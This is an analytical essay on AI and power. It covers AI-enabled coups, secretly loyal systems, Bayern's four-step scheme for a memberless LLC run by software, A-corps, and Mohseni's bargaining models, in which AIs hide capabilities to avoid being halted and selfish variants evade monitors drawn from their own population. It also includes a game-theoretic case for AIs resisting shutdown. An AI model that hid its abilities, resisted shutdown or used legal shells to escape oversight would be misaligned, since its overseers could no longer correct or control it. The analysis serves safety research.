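The most detailed treatment of people using AI to take power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and they can refuse. If AI systems do this work, the dictator needs far fewer willing people. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or the head of a company. They might also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while serving someone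 else, such as an executive at the company that trained them. Since AI increasingly helps to build new AI, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

People using AI to seize power is a different danger from an AI with goals of its own. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists AI that disempowers humans separately from a few people who take over a democratic country, and many policies address only one of these. But the two might be hard to tell apart. An executive who believes that a system is secretly loyal to her has no better evidence than its good behaviour, which Christiano warns against relying on. Whether she is using the AI to take power or it is using her, their actions would look the same until one no longer needs the other.

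A legal identity is one of the most useful things an ally can provide to an AI. Software cannot ordinarily open a bank account, sign a lease or sue a customer in its own name, but a person or company can do these things on its behalf.

### A company with no human members

US law may allow people to create a company that software controls and no human owns. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, bases this argument on the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a legal person, so it can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. Its owners are called members. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the LLC makes decisions, and the law largely leaves its content to the members.

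Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system to the LLC, along with the equipment it runs on and the rights to the software.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

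One person can form an LLC, and an LLC can own a computer. An operating agreement can also give legal force to a program's output, since some firms already pay their owners according to formulas that no human fully follows. Bayern (2019) explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that if the founder leaves and no members remain, the LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days under the model statute behind more than twenty states' laws. He argues that the operating agreement can change this default rule. New York's statute gives 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

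The software need not be intelligent. A program that brokers cloud storage would be enough, although it would need a lawyer on retainer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses it. Regulators could still fine the company, and the state could seek to dissolve it, but the company would have no owner with the right to overrule the software.

Matt Scherer, the main critic of this reading, thinks courts would not accept it. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in Scherer's view an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the statute also describes LLCs that temporarily have no members. Virginia even allows people to create an LLC before it has any members, with no default deadline for adding them.

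Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but it may not settle the matter. Legislatures allowed memberless LLCs so that lawyers could prepare a company for a future owner, and a judge might well see a difference between a company waiting for an owner and one designed never to have one. Bayern concedes the difference but doubts that the question would reach a judge in such a simple form. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it. It is hard to say how the neighbours have been wronged, and it would be unfair to let the seller take back the house and keep the money.

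Bayern also offers ways to achieve much the same result if courts insist that an LLC have members. Two LLCs could each become the only member of the other. Or an LLC could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can interfere with the software. Because US states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed, one permissive state would be enough. All of this is Bayern's prediction of how courts would rule.

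LoPucki accepts most of Bayern's legal analysis and finds it alarming. A company gives an algorithm an identity it can use to trade and build up wealth without revealing that it is an algorithm. The algorithm can also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. LoPucki thinks such entities would prosper first in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human competitors because they are harder to catch and cannot be imprisoned.

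LoPucki doubts that any one government could stop this. An algorithm could have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. Companies can move quickly to another legal system, and governments compete for their registration fees by offering lax rules. Officials often cannot tell who controls the companies they register. This is still a problem in the United States, where a federal law was meant to make companies report their true owners. Arbel and colleagues note that in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

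LoPucki's 2018 argument rested partly on the idea that software able to win at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go was good enough to run a profitable business, but skill at games turned out to be weak evidence of that. The emphasis on crime is also open to doubt, because a criminal algorithm would still need computers to run on, and whoever rents them out can switch it off. Honest trade looks like a safer way for an AI to accumulate influence, and a company helps with honest trade at least as much as with crime.

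### Who may run a company

Ordinary corporations are less open to this than LLCs. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and requires directors to exercise independent judgement. An AI therefore cannot lawfully make up the whole board of a Delaware corporation or a UK company. LLCs are more flexible, and Bayern points out that it has been common for decades for one business entity to manage another.

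State legislatures have begun to respond in different ways. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity. But Vermont allows an LLC to provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves through a consensus algorithm.

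The bans on personhood may not prevent an AI from controlling a company. In Bayern's scheme, the LLC is the legal person, and the AI only determines what it does. Ohio's proposal addresses this more directly, because it concerns the AI's job rather than its status. It would still be difficult to enforce against a company whose human manager approves whatever the software recommends. A government can also give an AI a title without changing who signs official documents, as Albania did when it named an AI system a minister.

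### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues would let AI run companies openly, as long as identifiable humans own the companies. They start from the difficulty of assigning blame for what AI agents do. Suppose you ask an AI assistant to improve your home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other developers. Three months later, the FBI tells you that your network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist. Before a court can decide who is liable, someone has to work out which AI did it and on whose behalf.

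They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and go to court like any other company. The owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could then issue limited permissions to other AIs. For example, one AI might be allowed to spend up to $100, and another to view network settings but not change them. Banks and customers would check each permission against a public registry. An action with a valid key would count as the company's action, and the company could not argue in its defense that a rogue copy of an AI was responsible. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for underfunding the company.

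The more ambitious part of the proposal concerns the AIs themselves. An AI can achieve little without money and computing power, so if the law can take these away, an AI that wants them has a reason to obey. It also has a reason to share its key only with AIs that have similar goals, since others might spend the company's assets on something else. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like coherent agents that respond to fines and lawsuits. This turns the usefulness of resources, which worries Carlsmith, into a means of control. (Goldstein and Salib have argued elsewhere for giving AI rights as a basis for trade with humans.)

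They do not expect everyone to join voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would prefer not to know who the customer is. So they would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps in public dealings, and require businesses to check that they do. They respond to LoPucki's fear that companies would move to wherever the rules are loosest by arguing that governments can control access to large markets and to computing power.

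The registry would be useful even if the theory of incentives is wrong, because it would connect an AI's actions to a human owner. But the incentives work best against small offences. Damages cannot exceed what the company owns, so they would not deter an AI that expected one illegal act to put it beyond the reach of the courts. Arbel and colleagues reply that other A-corps, which profit from the legal order, would help defend it. That is plausible as long as no small group of A-corps is strong enough to gain more by changing the legal order.

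They also consider the objection that successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that AI will produce much of the economy's wealth anyway, that governments can tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still control governments, and a registry cannot resolve that doubt.

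### Whether legal title matters

For most purposes, an AI needs only one cooperative human to control a company. Bayern argues that because a single-member LLC is plainly legal, anyone willing to be the member can authorise software to run it. That person can also provide valid signatures and a name for the bank's records. *Autonomous Organizations* notes that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording the deeds to a house.

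The arrangement has a weakness for the AI, because a sole human member with legal title can take everything back at will. Suppose the member receives $2,000 a month for signing, and the company has built up $5 million. By default, the member can rewrite the operating agreement, dismiss the AI and keep the money. Bayern therefore considers a lone founder fragile and prefers several members who can act only unanimously. A reluctant human signatory is also someone the AI cannot fully control and a prosecutor can question.

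That check is most useful when the company is small and the signatory understands it. Tarn's directors held full legal title but still needed their agent. Christiano describes the same dependence on a larger scale. Military leaders give an order, the automated forces ignore it, and the leaders can respond only through the same systems. This could happen under existing law, and a law requiring human generals would not prevent it.

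Requiring human directors does some good, since it preserves a person who can refuse and whom a court can punish. It does much less to show who controls the company. To find that out, a regulator would have to ask what happened the last time the director refused, and whether the company could have operated without the AI for long enough to enforce the refusal.

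## Bargaining theory: why being needed gives leverage

When a director refuses to sign an AI manager's proposal, the result depends on how well each side could do without the other. Bargaining theory predicts how two parties will divide a gain that they can only make together. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution in 1950. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points.

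Suppose humans and an AI can produce 100 together. The AI alone could produce 40 and the humans alone 10, so cooperation adds 50. If the humans get h, the product of the two sides' gains is (h − 10)(60 − h), which is largest when h is 35. Each side gets what it could make alone plus half of the 50. Now suppose the AI improves until it could make 95 alone, while the humans alone could make only 2, because AI-run firms have bought most of the land and machines. Cooperation then adds only 3, and the humans get 3.5, though the AI bargains no harder than before and they may work as well as ever.

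The two sides gain equally only if they have equal bargaining power. A party that is more patient, acts faster or can commit itself to a position may get more than half of the gain. If the AI took 80% of the gain, the humans would get 20 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Humans lose much more by bargaining badly in the first case, when the AI still needs them.

What humans had before the AI existed does not affect the calculation. If they used to produce 30, getting 35 is an improvement and getting 20 is a loss. They would still accept 20, because refusing would now leave them with 10.

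### Mohseni's model

Mohseni builds a model of humans and AI around this difference between the disagreement point and the pre-AI baseline. The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If humans get share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productively humans use resources. More resources always help, but each addition helps less than the one before.

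Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI then raises s by giving people better technology, so they can be as well off as before with a share of only 1/s. At s = 5, that share is 0.2.

The AI uses the rest for a goal of its own. It produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans get enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Below that threshold, its output falls to a fraction θ of this amount. An AI with θ = 0 can produce nothing without humans, and one with θ = 1 loses nothing by doing without them. The model has four more quantities:

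- α is the AI's alignment, meaning the weight it gives to the human payoff as against its own output.
- δ is the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails.
- γ is what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- p is the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1.

Even without a war, humans could lose half of what they had (δ = 0.5) if bargaining failed, because AI-run firms could outbid them for land and energy. Their disagreement point would then be about 0.32, so a deal worth 0.4 would be better than no deal, though much worse than the 0.63 they had before AI. Mohseni would not call this deal "mutualism", a biological term he reserves for relationships in which both sides do better than they would without each other.

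### What humans can get through exchange

An AI that gives no weight to human interests (α = 0) gives humans resources only in return for what they add. On its own, with all the resources, it can produce θκ. With human help it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from any deal in which the human share x is below 1 − θ. At s = 5, humans need a share of more than 0.2 to be as well off as before. If the share that sustains their work is smaller than that, exchange can keep them as well off only while θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.5, a wide range of deals would benefit both sides. At θ = 0.9, the AI will give up at most a tenth of the resources, which leaves humans with a payoff of 0.39.

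This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability increases what it gains from human help and what it can do alone by the same proportion. An AI could be brilliant at science and still have to pay people well if it could not build or repair the factories that make its chips. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, as well as AI's capability.

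If we also count the damage humans could do, they can stay above their baseline only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than the share they need. Suppose θ is 0.9 and people could destroy 15 units of output. If the AI could produce at most 100 units, γ is 0.15 and the total is 0.25, which is enough. If it could produce 1,000 units, the same threat brings the total to only 0.115. Threats also leave humans less secure than usefulness does, because an AI that pays people only to avoid harm would be better off if they did not exist, and so has a reason to try to disarm them.

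An AI that depends completely on humans may still give them a poor deal. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, it offers only what keeps them working or what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. If δ is 0.5 and a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working, humans end up with 0.32, half their pre-AI payoff. Mohseni also gives an example in which capability, independence and the AI's bargaining power all rise together. Humans in this example need a third of the resources, so a good deal remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. But they fall below their baseline when θ is only about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power is already too high.

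Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the price of human help, but no AI would offer more than 1 − θ, the full value of that help to it. Comparative advantage, the principle that even a worse worker can be worth hiring, has the same limit, because what humans add must be worth more than the share they require. In biology, too, a partner can be lost when it no longer adds enough. Most complex cells depend on mitochondria, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

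### How much an AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, an AI with no concern for people loses output on every unit of resources it leaves them. To restore humans to their baseline at s = 5, an AI has to give up a fifth of what it could produce (0.2κ), which raises their payoff from zero to 0.63. It will accept this only if α × 0.63 is greater than (1 − α) × 0.2κ, which sets a minimum for α under any method of bargaining. If the AI can dictate the terms, α has to be higher, because the AI stops giving once it would lose more from the next small piece than it values the benefit to humans, and the last pieces of the human share bring less benefit than the first.

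| Capability κ | Output the AI gives up | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The required values of α depend on the units used for human welfare and for the AI's output, and no natural exchange rate connects the two, so they are not absolute scores for how well the AI behaves. If the AI's output is paperclips, counting them in boxes of ten turns a capability of 100 into 10 and lowers the required α from 0.97 to 0.76, though the AI is the same. The meaningful result is that the requirement gets closer to perfect alignment as capability rises, whatever units are used, as long as they stay fixed.

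That result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As an AI becomes more capable, the worth of an extra unit of resources to it, relative to its worth to humans, must grow without limit. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might fit this description, but one that wants to run one railway well would not. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, and none required an α of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability.

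An AI may also care about a proxy for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. In the model, this has the same effect as lower alignment. If only a tenth of the measure reflects real welfare and the rest never changes, an AI with an α of 0.9 bargains like one with an α of 0.47. This is a small formal version of Christiano's worry about institutions that pursue what people can measure.

### Promises that a rising power cannot make

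If both sides can foresee how a fight would end, they should prefer to agree on roughly that outcome and avoid the losses from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states go to war anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises his two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, and they sometimes cannot commit to keeping an agreement.

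The commitment problem is worst when one side's power is growing. Suppose humans and an AI now produce 100 together, of which the humans get 35, as in the first example. If the AI develops further, they will produce 200 together next year, but the AI could then make 190 alone and the humans only 4. Splitting the gain from working together equally would give the humans 7. They would let development continue in return for a guaranteed 40, and the AI would agree, since the remaining 160 is far more than the 65 it gets now. But once the AI can make 190 alone, it has no reason to keep giving them 40. The humans can foresee this, so they stop its development while they still can, and both sides miss a deal that would have made them better off.

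Mohseni proves a general version in which humans can halt the AI's development after a first period and keep the terms they already have. A binding promise from the AI would prevent this kind of wasteful halting, as would enough alignment, but moderate alignment can make it more common. In one numerical example, humans halted wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations when alignment (α) was 0, in 86% when it was 0.8, and in none when it was at least 0.998. Partial alignment improved the first deal, which gave humans more to lose by continuing.

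A device for enforcing the AI's promises would have to work even if the AI could later outthink the device's designers. The AI would also bargain with people over the device's terms. Mohseni concludes that people should build such devices while they can still halt AI development, because later the AI would have more say over the terms.

The model assumes that humans can halt development together. Tarn's directors could not realistically stop using their agent while Calder used its own, and a country that halted alone might have the same problem. If nobody can halt, no opportunity is wasted, but humans have to accept the worse deal in the second period.

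In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between humans and AI with broadly human capabilities. AI could become more powerful quickly and in sudden jumps, which would make promises hard to believe. The two sides would also struggle to judge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret how AI systems work, and humans and AIs analyse information differently.

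An AI could add to that uncertainty by hiding what it can do. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell whether it is aligned. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and an evaluation would catch it hiding its abilities 30% of the time, hiding has an expected value of 7. A capable AI will then hide if the other downsides of hiding add up to less than 7. Mohseni shows that, if highly capable AIs are not too common, aligned and misaligned ones will both hide. The evaluation therefore does not reveal whether an AI is aligned, even when it catches the AI hiding.

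The conclusion holds only for AIs that value continuing and have no strong objection to deception. Developers could try to train an AI to report its abilities honestly even if this led people to halt it, and the model would not apply to an AI that did so. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to look weak.

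### Which AIs spread, and which humans keep leverage

The argument so far assumes one AI with fixed goals, but developers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems. Suppose one variant leaves a fifth of its resources to humans while another leaves nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish variant will spread unless sanctions take at least a fifth of its resources on average. If monitors detect it half the time and confiscate 30% of its resources when they do, it loses 15% on average and spreads. If they confiscate half, it loses 25% on average and dies out.

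Monitoring becomes less reliable if the monitors come from the same AI population they watch. In one example, monitors detect selfish variants 80% of the time when such variants are rare, but less often as they spread, and confiscate half of what each one has. The selfish variants disappear if they make up less than 50% of the population, but above that share, too few honest monitors remain to stop them. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

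These results show which variant wins but not how soon. With no sanctions, a selfish variant that starts with 1% of AI resources would have to double its resources about 33 times to reach half the total. That would take a very long time at the usual pace of economic growth, but companies can replace one piece of software with another in days. Developers may also retire a misaligned model, or customers may stop using it, which is a sanction in Mohseni's terms. Careful selection by developers is more like dog breeding than natural selection, and it could make kindness to humans an advantage.

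Humans also bargain as many separate parties. Suppose AI-run companies cannot operate without 1,000 electricians, and 5,000 equally good ones want the work. The electricians will undercut each other until those hired earn no more than they would without the job, however badly the companies need them. A union that all 5,000 joined could hold out for far more. Mohseni's more general result on chokepoints is that being needed protects people only if nobody can undercut them.

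Control over chips and data centres is one possible chokepoint that some proposals for governing AI rely on. It would give leverage to whoever holds it, but may not help anyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite making up 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. The elite stays above its pre-AI baseline without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment level (α) of 0.81 to stay above theirs even when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and lose more if talks fail. If the majority had the elite's bargaining power and cost of conflict, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

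### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

Mohseni proves what follows if θ rises or γ falls, but he assumes that both will happen as AI becomes more capable. He also assumes that AI will bargain better, that humans will lose more if talks fail, that goals are insatiable, and that variants which keep more resources will spread.

The choice of Nash's solution makes less difference. Mohseni tried two other bargaining rules on 512 combinations of parameters, and where θ was above 0.8, the median α required was between 0.96 and 0.98 under all three. The results varied more between rules in how often exchange alone would be enough. The percentages from these calculations describe the range of parameters Mohseni chose, not the probability of what will happen.

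An AI that cares only about its own goal will not give more in exchange for human help than the help is worth to it. This condition on exchange is probably the most useful result, because it needs few assumptions. The precise alignment figures are less informative, since they depend on the choice of units and on a guess about what future AI will want.

### Would an AI that needs nothing leave people alone?

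In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that when a group loses influence, it becomes easier to harm, but others also have less reason to harm it. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who do not control governments or stand in the way of anyone's plans. If humans became similarly unimportant, AIs would have little to gain by attacking them.

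This is a good argument against deliberate extermination, but an unimportant group can still live on valuable land. Farmers and miners had reason to displace hunter-gatherers even if they did not fear them. Barnett considers a similar objection, that humans unintentionally harm wild animals by building and farming. He expects people to fare better because they can negotiate agreements and may be able to keep up by enhancing their own abilities. AIs might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each AI could one day be weaker than its successors.

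In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that such norms would survive. He thinks human norms are stable because nearly everyone cares about them for their own sake and will punish the few who do not. If almost all agents followed rules only when doing so benefited them, police and judges would do the same. Byrnes also argues that a negotiated peace could amount to extortion. AIs that could profit from seizing what humans own might accept payment to hold back, but they would demand more as humans became weaker.

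Barnett replied that even then humans would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy much larger. He expected them to have at least a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this. A full defence would have to explain why humans would get enough of the larger total. In Mohseni's model, growth alone does not guarantee them any particular amount, because a bargain protects only what they could get without a deal.

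Mohseni accepts Barnett's point in one case. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, then δ is 0 and they keep their pre-AI standard of living. The AI gains nothing from them and leaves them alone. For people to end up worse off, the AI must want resources they use. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI goals will be insatiable, which nobody has settled.

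Growth may also greatly reduce the resources needed to support humans. If s rises to 500, they need only 0.2% of the resources to be as well off as before. If s stays at half of the AI's capability, κ, as both rise, even an AI that dictates terms needs an α of about 0.84 however capable it becomes, instead of one approaching 1. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point, whereas an open-ended goal can use any amount. However little humans need, an AI that gives them no weight still has no reason to provide it.

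These calculations measure how well people live, but people may also want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni shows that if they value this enough, some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goal is bounded and meeting their material needs takes almost no resources. An AI must be more aligned to accept more effective oversight, because such oversight is more likely to change its goal. People in the comfortable retirement Barnett describes could therefore live well and still have lost power in Ngo's sense.

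### Trade backed by legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs legal rights so that they have a stake in peace. They argue that under present law, humans and misaligned AGIs would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The owner of a misaligned AI will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. If they leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with less than if neither had.

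A right not to be switched off would not reliably solve this. It would benefit AIs at humans' expense, so AIs might well doubt that humans would keep respecting it. Threatening punishment would not help either, since an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could offer a vaccine in return for computing time and go to court if the buyer did not provide it. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the trades can continue unless one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

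The calculation ignores discounting, which means counting later gains as worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. Peace is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A discount that small could be realistic if AIs and humans make thousands of trades a day, but the argument then depends on a great deal of valuable trade.

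Trade also does not remove the risk that one side attacks out of fear. A side that expects to be attacked still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading peacefully, so peace requires trust as well as profit. Uncertainty about each other's strength and intentions, which Goldstein expects to be severe, could destroy that trust. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, partly because a sudden gain in power would make humans' promises to respect AIs' other rights less credible. They also reject broad privacy rights for AIs, which would make AI capabilities harder to judge.

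Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded historically. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each group had something to offer and neither was becoming vastly more capable than the other. This evidence therefore applies best to the early period when AI still needs people.

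Salib and Goldstein mostly limit their argument to that period. They set aside AIs powerful enough to reliably defeat humanity, and they accept that rights will stop protecting humans if human labour becomes worthless to AI. They think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time. Mohseni agrees that rights can support trade while the trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, but in his model the trade's value falls to zero as the AI becomes independent. The law could still protect people after that if someone enforced it. Humans too weak to enforce it themselves would have to rely on other AIs to do so, or on developers having built respect for the law into the AI itself.

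## Economic models: wages, ownership and who really decides

Mohseni assumes that AI will need human work less and less. Economists have modelled that change directly, starting with wages. But people whose work is worth little might still have power, because they own the companies or make the final decisions in running them.

### Why a worse worker can still find work

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task. He argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could have well-paid jobs anyway. In Smith's main example, a fixed amount of computing can produce $1,000 in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose she would produce only $50 as an engineer. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and she sees the patients, but only $1,050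 if they swap.

The human is worse at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in medicine, because she gives up 25 cents of engineering work for each dollar of medical work, while the AI gives up two dollars.

This depends on AI having more valuable work to do elsewhere. Smith thinks it always will, because computing power is limited at any given moment and human work doesn't use it. When readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap, he replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses and therefore the cost of diverting it to anything else. If average income reached $10 million, people might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment with a human doctor.

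Smith makes an exception for resources that humans and AI both need. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after cars arrived, but the city land and human effort they required had more valuable uses. If the owners of AI can turn energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to prevent this. He also thinks the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI before energy does. When he republished the essay in 2026, he made the exception more prominent and called for laws to stop data centres taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

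### Why wages tend towards the cost of computing

Comparative advantage gives the doctor something useful to do, but it doesn't keep her pay from falling. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any given level. Suppose computing becomes so plentiful that the most valuable engineering is already getting done, and the next unit of computing goes into medicine. The doctor does a fifth of what that unit can do, so no hospital will pay her more than a fifth of its price. She can earn at most $200 if a unit costs $1,000, and at most $20 if it costs $100.

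In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages end up if AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and if computing power grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, where everyone earns what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output.

In Smith's example, the AI leaves medicine to the human. Restrepo argues that this division of labour cannot last for bottleneck work, his term for work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Likely examples are energy production, logistics and science. If only people delivered goods, factories run by AI would produce more every year while deliveries stayed the same. An extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth using computing for deliveries too. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts,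 may stay entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it.

Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, a worker is worth the computing it would take to replace her. Suppose that is 50 units a year, and each unit could produce $1,000 of output elsewhere. Her work then adds $50,000 a year, so she earns $50,000. An employer that had to pay her more would use computing instead, and if she earned less, a rival could profit by hiring her and using the computing for something else. Jobs that remain entirely human pay less than it would cost to automate them, since otherwise firms would automate those too.

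If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing, H is all human work measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A is what one unit of computing adds to output. Labour's share of income is therefore H/(Q + H). With 100 workers like the one above, H is 5,000 units and total wages are $5 million. If the economy also has 5,000 units of computing, it produces $10 million and workers get half. If computing grows to 495,000 units, the economy produces $500 million and workers get 1%, although nobody's pay has fallen. As computing keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero.

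That may take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. By those estimates, the computers would be equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 people. He also cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴.

In this model, labour's share of income is also the share of output that workers can withhold. If all 100 workers in the richer economy went on strike, output would fall by 1%. When production needs both people and machines, a general strike can stop nearly all of it, whatever share of income goes to wages. Restrepo ends by saying that "we would not be missed" after AGI, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

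Smith is partly right about the price of computing. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a positive level, however much computing there is, but does not keep rising. If AI also does scientific research, new knowledge makes both computing and people more productive. Wages can then grow indefinitely, as Smith hopes, while labour's share of income still approaches zero.

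### How far wages could fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into small tasks of differing complexity, all of which contribute to output. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. One unit of capital, such as computers or robots, does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.

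Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. From then on, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one example with these amounts, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%, even though some tasks can still be done only by people.

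Investment pushes the other way, because it makes capital more plentiful and labour scarcer. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
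| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fast at first, with a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

If some tasks always remain for humans, the effect on wages depends on how fast the other tasks are automated. With the parameters Korinek and Suh use, wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by more than 18% a year. If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow by 12% a year in the long run but output grows by 18%, so labour's share of output falls towards zero even as workers get richer. (Korinek and Suh write that labour's share approaches one in this case, but this contradicts their own growth rates.) Labour keeps a stable share of output only if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by 9% a year or less.

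Restrepo seems more optimistic, since he shows that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, though his starting point is an economy with no computing at all. His proof imagines a few workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce what they used to. If this would raise total output, a competitive economy would already have moved them, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much. Wages could still fall far from a the level they reach before full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, they collapse from a peak that existing machines helped create to the level of an economy where machines can do nothing.

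Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They also question the assumption of constant returns, because materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

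Smith's exception makes a large difference in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. When they add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about 10 years. Labour stops being scarce after about 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for humans.

The timing also depends on whether computing or software holds automation back. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, firms replace workers gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a worker's wage can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task she could do.

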